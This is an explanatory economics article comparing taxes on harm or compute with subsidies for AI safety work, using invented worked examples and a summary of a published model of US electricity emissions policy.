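# Subsidising AI safety work or taxing compute: how much of the best achievable welfare a subsidy recovers

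## The three instruments and how economists compare them

Governments can respond to an activity that harms outsiders in two broad ways, by making the activity more expensive or by making a safer alternative cheaper. Economists have compared the two for about a century, mostly for pollution. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments could, for example, tax the computing power that AI systems use or fund work that makes those systems safer. This section uses coal and wind power to introduce the terms of the comparison.

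### Putting a price on harm

A coal-fired power station sells electricity to its customers and sends smoke over its neighbours, who get nothing for it. The smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. In *The Economics of Welfare*, published in 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou traced the problem to a gap between an investor's return and society's. Investors do too much of an activity when their own return is larger than society's, and too little when it is smaller. Pigou listed smoke prevention among the activities that get too little investment, because a factory owner who pays for cleaner chimneys bears the whole cost while the town gets most of the benefit. He also listed scientific research, because its discoveries soon pass to people who never paid for them. Pigou thought the state could close such gaps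 with "bounties and taxes". Economists now call a charge on a harmful activity a Pigouvian price if it equals the harm that one more unit does to others.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what such a price achieves. A megawatt-hour of coal power costs $40 to produce and does $30 of damage through smoke, so its full cost is $70. A nearby wind site can supply a single megawatt-hour for $55. The two buyers are a hospital, which values a megawatt-hour at $100, and an office block that leaves its lights on overnight, which values one at $50. With no policy, both buy coal power at $40. A Pigouvian price of $30 raises the price of coal power to $70. The hospital switches to wind, which reduces the full cost of its power from $70 to $55, a gain of $15. The office turns its lights off, which gives up $50 of benefit but saves the full cost of $70, a gain of $20. The welfare gain, meaning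 the change in everybody's benefits minus everybody's costs compared with no policy, is $35. Tax payments don't affect this total, since what one party pays another receives.

That $35 is the first-best gain. First best means the outcome when a separate instrument corrects each relevant market failure, and smoke is the only failure here. Now suppose the government cannot charge for smoke and instead pays the wind farm a little over $15. Wind undercuts coal and one buyer switches, which yields the same $15 gain as before, but the office lights stay on. The subsidy's recovered share is its welfare gain divided by the first-best gain, which here is 15/35, or 43 percent.

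That calculation depends on what the extra wind power replaces. Here each megawatt-hour of wind replaces one of coal, so the diversion ratio (the units of one good displaced when a price change brings one more unit of another into use) is one. If cheap power had also led the office to install electric heating, part of the benefit would have been lost to rebound, the extra activity that follows when a policy makes an activity cheaper, safer or more attractive.

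### Second best

A government that cannot charge for smoke can at most achieve the second best, which is the best outcome available without at least one of the instruments that the first best requires. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general problem in 1956. When one condition for efficiency cannot be met, meeting the others may not help and can do harm.

The wind farm is an example. In an efficient market, goods sell for what they cost to produce, and wind power at $55 meets that condition. But when polluters pay nothing for smoke, pricing wind at cost keeps both buyers on coal, and selling it at a loss is better. Or suppose a monopolist had been holding the price of coal power at $65. The hospital would have bought wind and the office would have switched off, which happens to be the first-best outcome. Breaking up the monopoly would restore a textbook condition for efficiency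 and lower the price to $40, but the whole $35 would be lost.

Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that policymakers who can reach neither the first best nor the second best should, under fairly general conditions, still meet the first-best conditions one at a time. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) disputes this and maintains the original position that a policy's effect on welfare varies with its context. On that view, no general rule ranks taxes above subsidies when both are imperfect, so economists have to work out each case separately.

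### Why developers spend too little on safety

Both of the gaps that Pigou described apply to AI developers, who are not charged for the harm they cause others or paid for the benefit others get from their research. Weil (2024) discusses each in *The limits of liability*. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable systems, while third parties who had no say bear most of the risk. Safety research is a public good, because one laboratory can use an idea without leaving less of it for another, and the laboratory that had the idea cannot easily keep it from rivals. That laboratory therefore pays the full cost of developing a technique but receives only a fraction of its value.

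Competition makes matters worse, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence guided by more than 100 experts. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off when competing with each other. Incentives to prevent harm are weakest where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of the report's examples is software that produces intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm to victims does not appear in the developer's accounts.

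The shortfall is probably larger for work on rare catastrophes than for work on everyday failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that developers compete to stop chatbots from inventing facts because customers notice. Work on a rare catastrophe wins few sales. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples in the question included frequent, smaller failures such as biased decisions, that share hardly changed, but fewer respondents chose "much more". These answers are opinions and only indirect evidence of how much spending would be efficient, but they point in the same direction as the theory.

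A language model provider may invest too little even in everyday reliability. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider's safety training helps every client, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over access fees.

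Because there are two market failures, the first-best policy needs two instruments. One charges developers for the risk they create, and the other uses public money to cover the part of safety research's value that developers cannot capture. A safety subsidy is therefore part of the ideal policy, but it is uncertain how much it achieves without a charge for risk.

### A price on risk, a tax on compute, a subsidy for safety

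The AI counterpart of a charge on smoke is a price on risk, either as liability for damage after the event or as a charge on expected harm beforehand. A compute tax is more like a tax on each tonne of coal, because it doesn't depend on how much harm a particular system does. Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run AI systems, and the tax can be charged on chips, training computation or AI use. A safety subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of developing or applying techniques that make AI systems less harmful.

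Abatement is effort that lowers the harm per unit of an activity without replacing the activity. A tax on the harm encourages abatement, but a tax on the activity alone does not. Suppose a coal power station can fit a filter that costs $5 per megawatt-hour and catches half its smoke. If the station pays $30 per megawatt-hour for its smoke, the filter cuts that charge by $15, so the station fits it. A tax on each tonne of coal would give the station no reason to do so, because the filter would not reduce the tax. Where a government cannot tax the harm itself, it can use a two-part instrument, which combines a tax on the activity with a subsidy for abatement.

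One obstacle to pricing the risk is that an official who has to set a charge equal to expected harm knows neither the probability nor the size of the loss. The danger from the most advanced systems consists largely of unlikely but enormously harmful events, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe as difficult to quantify in advance. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves afterwards.

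Liability avoids the need for that forecast by charging for harm after it occurs, but the developer must then forecast the harm when deciding what to release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who decides how widely to release a system and afterwards pays for all the harm to households. If the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs about the risk, the developer makes the best choices for society. An optimistic developer gives too little weight to damages it doesn't expect to owe, and one that expects no harm always releases the system. An up-front charge could correct for this by charging optimists more, but only the developer knows what it believes, so every developer has a reason to claim to be pessimistic. When the risk is uncertain enough, Guerreiro and colleagues prefer to require a trial on a limited number of users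 and let the regulator approve or withdraw the system based on the results.

Another problem is that the damage can far exceed what a firm is able to pay. If a firm worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. The firm can lose no more than it has, so its expected payment is only $50 million, or 1/200 of the expected harm. Insurance adds little at this scale, since Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, in which a system causes a smaller harm that the firm can pay for and that is a sign of the larger danger. This method fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums according to risk, which for the worst outcomes would amount to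 a Pigouvian tax. These premiums avoid the limit on what firms can pay, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

Compute is easier to observe than risk, and a government can fund safety work without knowing the probability of disaster. But the subsidy has its own measurement problem. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes systems more capable, and that even genuine safety research can have that effect.

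### What safety work does to risky activity

Wind power reduces smoke by replacing coal. Safety work may or may not replace risky AI activity, and much of the case for or against a subsidy depends on whether it does.

Safety work can be a substitute for capability research (work on more powerful systems), because researchers and chips are scarce and those that go to safety may come out of the effort to build stronger systems. It can also be abatement, like the filter. The model in Gan separates the two effects. A laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. If extra safety compute comes out of capability research, progress slows, and the safety work has displaced some of the dangerous activity. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on their original dates, and the safety work acts only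 by building knowledge that reduces later danger. In the main scenario, safety work that customers fund, with the heaviest effort early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers give up at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. The 75 percent is assumed, not estimated, so the result shows only that safety work can remove a good deal of risk without displacing any capability research, which a pure substitute could not do.

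Safety work can instead be a complement, making more of the risky activity worthwhile. In Tsoy's model, accidents such as bad advice to a customer are a cost of using AI. Safer models lower that cost, so firms produce more and use the model more. Trout similarly observes that unreliability has probably slowed the adoption of AI in the core business of finance. The increase in use can outweigh the reduction in harm per use. If a technique cuts the harm per use by 30 percent and use then grows by 50 percent, total harm rises by 5 percent. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so it does not establish whether work on catastrophic risk has the same effect. It might, if a company releases a powerful system sooner because it trusts its safeguards more.

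The same piece of research can affect risky activity in all three ways. A better way of making a system follow instructions may draw staff from other projects, reduce the damage per use and open up new markets. A subsidy pays for all three effects, and its net effect depends on their relative sizes.

### Three kinds of number

Studies of these policies measure success in different units, so their figures do not form a single ranking. Some report welfare, from which the share a policy recovers can be calculated directly. Others fix a target, such as a given cut in emissions, and report how much more one policy costs than another to reach it. Models of AI risk often report the probability of catastrophe.

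Converting one measure into another takes information that the studies may not contain. Suppose that a tax reaches a target for $20 and a subsidy reaches it for $40. If reaching the target is worth $100, the gains are $80 and $60, and the subsidy recovers 75 percent of what the tax achieves. If it is worth $45, the gains are $25 and $5, and the subsidy recovers 20 percent, although the cost ratio is still two to one. Converting a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent into a recovered share would take even more information: a value for the catastrophe avoided, a deduction for the services that customers lost, and a calculation of the best that any policy could have done.

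## Calculating how much of the best outcome a subsidy recovers

The share of the best outcome that a subsidy recovers depends mostly on how people respond to prices, so a few assumptions about those responses are enough to calculate it. The calculation depends on whether the subsidy pays for a substitute, such as wind power in place of coal, or for abatement, such as a chimney filter or an AI safety technique. The two derivations below don't come from published sources and use invented numbers, but the ideas behind them go back to the 1970s.

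### Acting on related goods

Sandmo (1976), in *Direct versus indirect Pigovian taxation*, considered a government that can tax purchases of a good but cannot tax only its harmful uses. Taxes or subsidies on other goods may then help. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, argued that a government unable to act on the harmful good can partly remedy the harm by acting on its substitutes or complements. In one of their examples, the best policy leaves the harmful good untaxed even though the government could tax it. This can happen when people cause different amounts of harm but must all pay the same rate. Wijkander (1985), in *Correcting externalities through taxes on/subsidies to related goods*, studied the same problem.

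Policies to reduce traffic congestion differ in how directly they target it. *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (Christiansen and Smith, 2009) distinguishes a charge on the congestion that each kilometre of driving causes, a tax on motor fuel, and a subsidy for public transport. The fuel tax also falls on people driving on empty roads, and the transport subsidy reduces congestion only if the new passengers would otherwise have driven. The corresponding policies for AI are a charge on risk, a tax on compute, and a subsidy for a safer substitute.

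The share of new passengers who would otherwise have driven is a diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the ratio in the other direction, as the fraction of consumers leaving one product after a price increase who switch to a particular other product. Competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge mergers, because two firms whose customers readily switch between them have more to gain from merging and raising prices. Economists estimate the ratios from how sales respond to prices, or by asking buyers what their second choice would have been.

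### A subsidy for a substitute

Suppose that buyers choose between a harmful good and a harmless substitute. A one-unit rise in the price of the harmful good cuts its use by a and raises use of the substitute by c. A one-unit rise in the price of the substitute cuts its use by b and raises use of the harmful good by c. The two cross-effects are equal as long as changes in buyers' incomes do not affect how much of either good they buy. The derivation also assumes that:

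- demand is linear, so that a, b and c are the same at every price;
- each good has a constant cost per unit and competition keeps its price equal to that cost, so buyers bear the whole of any tax and receive the whole of any subsidy;
- each unit of the harmful good does harm h to outsiders, and there is no other market failure;
- the government can raise and spend money at no extra cost to society.

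In the example, h is 10, a is 8, b is 7 and c is 5.6.

As a tax on the harmful good rises from zero, the first buyers to leave are those who barely preferred the good to their next choice. They lose almost nothing, and society avoids 10 of harm per unit. Buyers who leave when the tax reaches 6 give up 6 of benefit per unit, so society gains only 4. Once the tax equals the harm, raising it further gains nothing. By then the tax has removed 8 × 10 = 80 units, and the gain per unit has fallen evenly from 10 to zero, averaging 5. The first-best gain is therefore 80 × 5 = 400, or ah²/2 in symbols.

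Now suppose that the government cannot tax the harmful good and subsidises the substitute instead. Each one-unit increase in the subsidy removes c units of the harmful good, which saves hc, or 56. It also brings in b more units of the substitute, and the people who buy them value them at less than they cost to make. When the subsidy stands at s, that shortfall is s per unit, or bs in all. The government should keep raising the subsidy until the shortfall equals the saving, at bs = hc. The best subsidy is therefore

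s = h × c/b = 10 × 0.8 = 8.

Along the way, the net benefit of each increase falls evenly from 56 to zero. It averages 28, so a subsidy of 8 gains 224. In symbols, the gain is (hc)²/(2b). Dividing this by the first-best gain gives

recovered share = c²/(ab) = 31.36/56 = 56 percent.

The harm h cancels out. A more dangerous good calls for a larger subsidy, but the share that the subsidy recovers stays the same.

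The share is also the product of two diversion ratios, c/b and c/a. The ratio c/b is 0.8, so ten extra units of the substitute displace eight units of the harmful good and add two to total consumption. The ratio c/a is 0.7, so when a tax cuts consumption of the harmful good by ten units, buyers replace seven with the substitute. They do without the other three, which a subsidy would give them no reason to do.

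| | Tax of 10 on the harmful good | Subsidy of 8 on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Change in use of the harmful good | −80 | −44.8 |
| Change in use of the substitute | +56 | +56 |
| Change in total use | −24 | +11.2 |
| Harm avoided | 800 | 448 |
| Cost of the changes in use | 400 | 224 |
| Welfare gain | 400 | 224 |

Use of the substitute rises by 56 under both policies. The whole shortfall comes from the 35.2 units of the harmful good that the tax would have removed but the subsidy leaves in use. Removing them would have raised welfare by 5 each on average, or 176 in total, the difference between 400 and 224. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang, 2024) treats the search for the best imperfect tax as a statistical regression. It starts from the fact that, with linear demand, such losses grow with the square of the distance from the first best, so missing by twice as many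 units loses four times as much welfare.

The same squared relationship makes even a small tax valuable, because the first units people give up are the ones they value least. In the example, a tax of about 3.4, roughly a third of the harm, raises welfare as much as the best possible subsidy.

### A check against a published model, and the case of full recovery

The formula also fits the model in Main's *Subsidizing Non-Polluting Goods vs. Taxing Polluting Goods for Pollution Reduction* (2013). Dirty and clean producers sell an identical product, as electricity generators do, and each unit from a dirty producer does $25 of harm. Net social benefit is $725 with no policy, $889.5 with a tax equal to the harm and $800.2 with the best subsidy for clean producers. The subsidy therefore gains $75 of a possible $164, or 46 percent. Each extra clean unit displaces 0.571 dirty units, and each dirty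 unit removed by the tax adds 0.8 clean units. Multiplying those ratios also gives 46 percent. Main was surprised to find that clean output is the same under the tax and the best subsidy, as it is for the substitute in the table above.

The formula still holds when producers face rising costs, as they do in Main, provided that a, b and c describe how the whole market responds and not only how buyers respond.

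A subsidy can recover all of the best achievable welfare if the two goods are perfect substitutes and total demand is fixed. Every unit of demand that leaves one good must then go to the other, so a, b and c are equal, both diversion ratios are one, and the share is 100 percent. Buyers decide only which good to choose, and that depends on the difference between the two prices. A subsidy of 10 on the substitute changes this difference by as much as a tax of 10 on the harmful good. The hospital in the earlier electricity example needed its megawatt-hour at any of the prices on offer, so the wind subsidy did as much good there as the tax.

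In Main's model, the subsidy recovers less than half of the gain, even though clean and dirty units are perfect substitutes, because people buy more when the product is cheap. If the demand curve were ten times as steep, so that total purchases hardly responded to price, the share would rise to 91 percent.

Main also considers a government that can tax only part of the harm. With a tax of $15 on each dirty unit, the best subsidy for clean producers falls from $14.29 to $5.71, because only $10 of the harm per unit remains untaxed. The tax alone would recover 84 percent of the first-best gain, and the subsidy raises this to 91 percent. Davis and Sallee apply similar reasoning to electric cars in *Should Electric Vehicle Drivers Pay a Mileage Tax?* Electric cars cause congestion and accidents, which justifies taxing their mileage, but underpriced gasoline is a reason to set that tax low or even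 to pay people to drive them.

### What a government needs to know

Setting a Pigouvian price requires an estimate of the harm, but setting the best subsidy also requires the diversion ratio, which Sallee (2024), in *The Trouble with Green Subsidies*, doubts that governments will usually have. Suppose the government in the example pays a subsidy of 8 because it believes each extra unit of the substitute displaces 0.8 units of the harmful good, when the true figure is 0.4. The subsidy then avoids 224 of harm but wastes 224 on units that people value at less than their cost, so it gains nothing.

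The ratio may also justify a larger subsidy for plug-in hybrids than for fully electric cars, even though hybrids burn some gasoline. Sallee cites survey data in which the average plug-in hybrid buyer would otherwise have chosen a less efficient car than the average electric-car buyer would have. *Which Green Technology to Subsidize?* (2026), a study of electric vehicles in South Korea, combines each consumer's diversion ratios with the emissions that the cars would produce at that consumer's annual mileage, so displacing a heavily driven car counts for more.

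Most real substitutes also do some harm, which Sallee's formula subtracts from the subsidy. If the substitute in the example does 3 of harm per unit, each unit displaces 8 of harm and adds 3, so the best subsidy is 5, which gains 87.5. The first-best policy would now tax both goods, at 10 and 3, and gain 263.5. The recovered share falls from 56 percent to 33 percent, even though the substitute is less than a third as harmful as the good it replaces. If the substitute did 8 of harm per unit, the best subsidy would be zero.

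Part of the reason is that a subsidy makes the whole market bigger. Electric cars pollute less than gasoline cars but more than not driving, and a subsidy makes owning a car cheaper. Metcalf makes the same point about energy in *Tax Policies for Low-Carbon Technologies*, arguing that subsidies lower its average price, so consumers use more. Sallee adds that a bigger market is occasionally an advantage. For example, where utilities charge too much for each unit of electricity to recover their fixed costs, a subsidy offsets the overcharge.

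### The cost of public funds

So far, the results for both policies have been calculated on the assumption that a dollar of public money costs society a dollar. The true cost may be higher, because taxes on wages and profits discourage work and investment. Economists call the full cost of raising an extra dollar of revenue the marginal cost of public funds. According to Statistics Norway's *The size of the marginal cost of public funds* (2015), Norway has used a figure of 1.2, or an extra 20 cents per dollar, since an official report recommended it in 1997.

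This matters more for subsidies than the small figure might suggest, because the government usually pays for units that people would have bought anyway. Suppose that 50 units of the substitute sell without any subsidy. A subsidy of s now costs the government s × (50 + 7s), and a fifth of that is a loss to society. The net gain becomes

56s − 3.5s² − 0.2 × s × (50 + 7s) = 46s − 4.9s².

The best subsidy falls from 8 to about 4.7, and the gain falls from 224 to 108, which is 27 percent of the first-best gain. About 60 percent of the money goes to the 50 units that would have sold anyway. A government that ignored the cost of funds and kept the subsidy at 8 would recover only 14 percent of the first-best gain.

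A subsidy recovers much less when many people already buy the product. If nobody buys it yet, the best subsidy recovers 40 percent. If 280 units already sell, even a tiny subsidy costs more than it gains. Sallee expects this cost to grow as technologies such as wind, solar and electric cars mature, because a growing share of the money goes to people who would buy them anyway.

These shares don't count the revenue the tax raises as a benefit. If that revenue replaced other taxes and saved 20 cents per dollar, the subsidy would compare even less favourably. Sallee reports that some economists put the marginal cost of public funds at exactly one in a well-designed tax system, because the redistribution that taxes pay for offsets the damage they do. At a cost of one, the share would return to 56 percent. Sallee responds that actual tax systems may be some way from the ideal.

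### A subsidy for abatement

The formula for substitutes gives zero when safety research takes no compute from capability research. Such safety research can still reduce risk considerably, as in Gan's model, so a subsidy for it needs a different calculation.

Suppose people use 100 units of compute with no policy, and use falls by 10 units for each one-unit rise in price. As before, costs are constant and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Each unit of compute imposes a harm of 4 on outsiders. A safety technique can reduce that harm, but it doesn't benefit users, so none of them adopts it unless somebody else covers the cost.

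If the government fully funds a strong technique that costs 0.5 per unit of compute and leaves harm of 0.5 per unit, the price to users does not change and they still use 100 units. The technique and the remaining harm together cost society 1 per unit, down from 4, so the gain is 100 × 3 = 300.

The first-best policy would also make users pay that cost of 1. Use would fall by 10 units to 90. Users value those 10 units at between 0 and 1 more than the price, so society gains an average of 0.5 on each, or 5 in total. The first-best gain is therefore 305, and funding the technique recovers 98 percent of it.

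A tax on compute does much worse because, like the coal tax in the filter example, it gives nobody a reason to adopt the technique. The best such tax is 4 per unit, equal to the untreated harm. It cuts use from 100 to 60 units and gains an average of 2 on each of the 40 units removed, or 80 in total, which is 26 percent of the first-best gain. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) lists responses that such a tax does not encourage, including switching fuels, fitting a scrubber and finding another way to dispose of waste.

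The ranking reverses when the technique is weak, costing 0.3 and leaving harm of 3.2. Each treated unit then costs society 3.5 in total, so funding the technique gains 0.5 on each of the 100 units, or 50. The first-best policy also charges users that 3.5, which removes 35 units and adds 61 to the gain. The compute tax still gains 80, more than the subsidy, because it does not rely on the technique.

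| | Strong technique (cost 0.5, remaining harm 0.5) | Weak technique (cost 0.3, remaining harm 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First-best gain | 305 | 111 |
| Gain from funding the technique | 300 (98%) | 50 (45%) |
| Gain from the best compute tax | 80 (26%) | 80 (72%) |

With these numbers, funding beats the tax if the harm the technique removes per unit exceeds its cost by at least 0.8, a fifth of the untreated harm per unit. This threshold is higher if users respond more to price. If use fell by 20 units for each unit increase in price instead of 10, the tax would gain 160 and the threshold would double to 1.6.

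The comparison also assumes that the technique already exists. If the money has to fund research with a one-in-four chance of producing the strong technique, the expected gain is 75 before subtracting the cost of the research, slightly less than the 80 from the tax.

The government could instead require users to adopt the technique at their own expense. Christiansen and Smith point out that such a rule leads people both to abate and to consume less. For the weak technique, it would raise the price by 0.3, reduce use to 97 units and produce a gain of 60, compared with 50 when the government pays. The difference is small here because the technique is cheap.

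### Combining the subsidy with a tax

A government that can fund the technique and tax compute can achieve the first best by doing both. Once it has funded the technique, each unit of compute costs society the price users pay, plus the cost of the technique and the remaining harm. A compute tax equal to the last two makes users face the full cost. The tax has to include the cost of the technique because, with the subsidy, users don't otherwise pay it. With the strong technique, the tax is 1 and use falls to 90. With the weak one, the tax is 3.5 and use falls to 65.

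The tax raises enough to pay for the subsidy. With the strong technique, it brings in 90 and the technique costs 45. The 45 left over equals the harm that remains.

This is a two-part instrument, and it works like a bottle deposit. Nobody can bill people for littering, so the shop charges every buyer a deposit and refunds it to those who return the bottle. In the end, the people who litter pay. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, show that the tax and the subsidy can apply at different rates, to different goods and even to different people, and together still reproduce the effect of a Pigouvian price.

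For compute, the deposit would be a tax of 4 on every unit, with a refund equal to the harm that a technique removes. A user of the strong technique would get back 3.5 and pay 0.5 for the technique, for the same net charge of 1. An advantage of this version is that the government does not need to know what the technique costs, since users can compare that cost with the refund themselves. But it does need to know how much harm the technique removes, which for AI is harder to find out than the cost.

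Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, measure what the tax adds in a model of toxic waste. Ten thousand firms either pay for legal disposal or dump their waste and risk a fine. Inspectors cannot see most of the dumping, so the government subsidises legal disposal. The best subsidy on its own, 35 percent of the disposal cost, reduces dumping by 42 percent, but it also makes waste cheaper to produce, so total waste rises by 45 percent. The subsidy raises welfare by $155,000, which is 30 percent of the $514,000 that an enforceable tax on illegal dumping would gain.

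Adding a tax on the firms' products to the same subsidy raises the gain to $347,000. When Fullerton and Mohr choose both rates together, the subsidy rises to 64 percent, dumping stops and the gain reaches the full $514,000. Without the tax, the subsidy had to be modest because legal disposal also has a social cost, and a larger subsidy would have encouraged more of it. The tax limits total disposal, which allows a much larger subsidy. These figures leave out the cost of raising public funds. Including it would probably make the subsidy alone look worse relative to the combined policy, because the combined policy collects more than three times what it pays out.

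Full recovery depends on conditions that may not hold. Fullerton and Wolverton warn that if firms' production methods differ, a uniform subsidy will be too high for some and too low for others, and that a tax on output cannot adjust for harm that varies by time or place. Some sellers may escape the tax altogether. A generous payment for clean disposal might even lead people to create waste to claim the payment. Similarly, AI laboratories might relabel ordinary development as safety work, which is easier if, as Gan argues, the two are hard to tell apart.

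Fullerton and Wolverton find that when public funds are costly, the best subsidy in the combination equals the harm divided by the marginal cost of funds, at least in the simplest version of their model. With a harm of 10 and a marginal cost of funds of 1.2, the subsidy is about 8.3. The two-part instrument performs better than a subsidy alone under these conditions, although it no longer reaches the first best. Fullerton and Wolverton also expect the instrument to be temporary in some industries, since better monitoring may eventually allow a government to charge for the harm directly.

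### Rebound

The calculation so far assumes that funding the technique doesn't change how much compute is used. If use rises enough in response, an effect called rebound, the weak technique would not reduce total harm at all. It cuts the harm per unit by 20 percent, from 4 to 3.2. If use then grows by 25 percent, from 100 to 125 units, total harm is 125 × 3.2 = 400, the same as before.

Fullerton and Mohr show that, for small changes, total pollution rises if output increases by a larger percentage than pollution per unit falls. For larger changes, output has to increase by more than that percentage before total pollution rises. If a technique halves the harm per unit, use can double before total harm returns to its original level. The strong technique removes seven-eighths of the harm, so use can grow eightfold. Rebound is therefore mainly a threat to techniques that remove only a small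 share of the harm per unit.

Even when total harm stays the same, a subsidy can leave society better or worse off, depending on why compute use grew. Suppose the government pays 2.8 per unit to anyone who adopts the weak technique, which costs only 0.3. Compute becomes 2.5 cheaper and use rises to 125 units. Society spends 37.5 on the technique and loses another 31 on compute that people value at less than its cost. Total harm doesn't change, so the subsidy leaves society about 69 worse off. Raising the compute tax to 6 would cancel the overpayment and restore the first-best level of use.

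Use might instead grow by the same amount because the technique makes each unit of compute worth 2.5 more to users, as greater reliability does in Tsoy's model. Total harm is again unchanged, but users are 281 better off and society gains 244 after paying for the technique. The subsidy accounts for little of this gain, however, because users who value the technique at 2.5 would pay 0.3 for it themselves. It might account for more if the technique still had to be developed and no single user would pay to develop it.

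The size of the rebound from lower costs depends on how much firms already spend on abatement. Fullerton and Mohr cite American data in which producers of petroleum and coal products spent about two cents per dollar of output on controlling pollution, and producers of stone, clay and glass about a tenth of that. Subsidising such small amounts will hardly affect output. The same would be true of an AI developer that spends little on safety, unless the safeguards change how quickly it or its rivals release new systems.

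### When the gap is large

A subsidy used without a tax is likely to fall well short of the first best under the following conditions.

- **The subsidised good is a poor substitute for the harmful one.** Because the recovered share is the product of two diversion ratios, it falls quickly. Two ratios of 0.5 give a share of 25 percent.
- **Much of the best response is to use less.** This is the case when people would readily do without the harmful good at a higher price.
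- **The alternative does harm too.** The subsidy then has to be smaller, and it enlarges a market that ought to shrink.
- **Some harmful goods are much worse than others.** Sallee's example is a subsidy for renewable power, which gives nobody a direct reason to burn gas instead of coal.
- **Most recipients would have acted anyway, and public money is expensive.** The cost of paying them can exceed the benefit of persuading the rest.
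- **The available techniques leave most of the harm in place.** The same is true if they cost nearly as much as the harm they remove.
- **The subsidy makes the harmful activity cheaper or more attractive.** Extra use can then cancel the reduction in harm per unit.
- **The government does not know what the subsidy displaces.** It may then pay for a benefit that never arrives.

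## Renewable power subsidies in the United States electricity sector

In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) compared six policies for reducing carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from US electricity generation, which then accounted for about two-fifths of the country's CO2 emissions. They set each policy in their model at the level needed to reach the same total emissions, so the policies differ only in cost. A subsidy for renewable power cost about two and a half times as much as a price on emissions.

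### How the model works

The model has two periods. In the first, which lasts 5 years, renewable energy companies gain knowledge from research and from producing power. In the second, which lasts 20 years, that knowledge lowers their costs. Doubling either the stock of research or total past output cuts the cost of renewable power by about 10 percent. Companies capture only half the value of what they learn. The rest spills over to competitors, which is a second market failure alongside emissions.

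Coal, natural gas and renewables such as wind supply the same product. With no policy, coal generates 55 percent of electricity in the first period, gas 16 percent and renewables 3 percent. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants generate the rest, and their output is fixed. For the other three sources, each extra kilowatt-hour (kWh) costs more than the last, so a policy shifts the mix gradually. Coal emits 0.96 kg of CO2 per kWh and gas 0.42 kg. The price elasticity of demand is −0.20, so a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity reduces its use by 2 percent.

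The benchmark is a charge of $7 per ton of CO2 in both periods, which cuts emissions by 4.8 percent. Fischer and Newell find how strong each other policy must be to achieve the same cut. Because the climate benefit is the same for every policy, they don't have to put a value on it. They measure a policy's cost as the combined loss to consumers, producers and the government.

### Four ways to cut emissions

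The electricity sector can reduce emissions by generating from gas instead of coal, selling less electricity, producing more renewable power, or making future renewable power cheaper. An emissions price encourages all four. It adds 0.67 cents to the cost of a kWh from coal and 0.29 cents to one from gas, and in the second period it raises the price of electricity by 0.36 cents. Coal generators therefore lose 0.31 cents per kWh and cut their output, while gas generators gain 0.07 cents and expand. Renewable generators pay nothing and keep the whole price increase, which also makes research into cheaper renewable power more profitable.

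In the second period, coal generation falls by about 143 billion kWh a year. Renewables replace 66 billion of that and gas 36 billion, and consumers do without the remaining 40 billion or so.

A renewables subsidy has to achieve the same cut without the first two responses. It increases the supply of renewable power, which lowers the price of electricity by 0.19 cents per kWh. Coal and gas generators both lose that amount, so the subsidy doesn't favour gas over coal. Renewable output has to rise by 218 billion kWh, more than three times as much as under the emissions price. About 88 billion of this replaces coal and 108 billion replaces gas. The other 22 billion is extra consumption caused by the lower price.

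The diversion ratio from renewables to fossil fuels is therefore about 0.9, which is high, but more than half of the displaced power comes from the cleaner fossil fuel, so each extra renewable kWh avoids only about 0.6 kg of CO2. The last renewable kWh costs 1.4 cents more to produce than consumers pay for it. Ignoring any research that the subsidy encourages, the last ton of CO2 avoided costs about $23, compared with $7 under the emissions price.

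### What each policy costs

For each policy, the table gives the changes in the second period relative to no policy, and the cost over both periods as a multiple of the cost of the emissions price.

| Policy | Coal power | Gas power | Renewable power | Electricity use | Electricity price | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | −6.3% | +5.6% | +33% | −1.0% | +5.0% | 1.00 |
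| Performance standard | −7.3% | +13.0% | +50% | +0.4% | −2.2% | 1.41 |
| Fossil power tax | −3.7% | −16.1% | +58% | −1.7% | +8.8% | 1.61 |
| Renewables quota | −3.9% | −16.8% | +101% | +0.2% | −0.9% | 2.04 |
| Renewables subsidy | −3.9% | −16.8% | +109% | +0.5% | −2.7% | 2.47 |
| Research subsidy | −4.3% | −18.8% | +122% | +0.6% | −3.0% | 12.49 |

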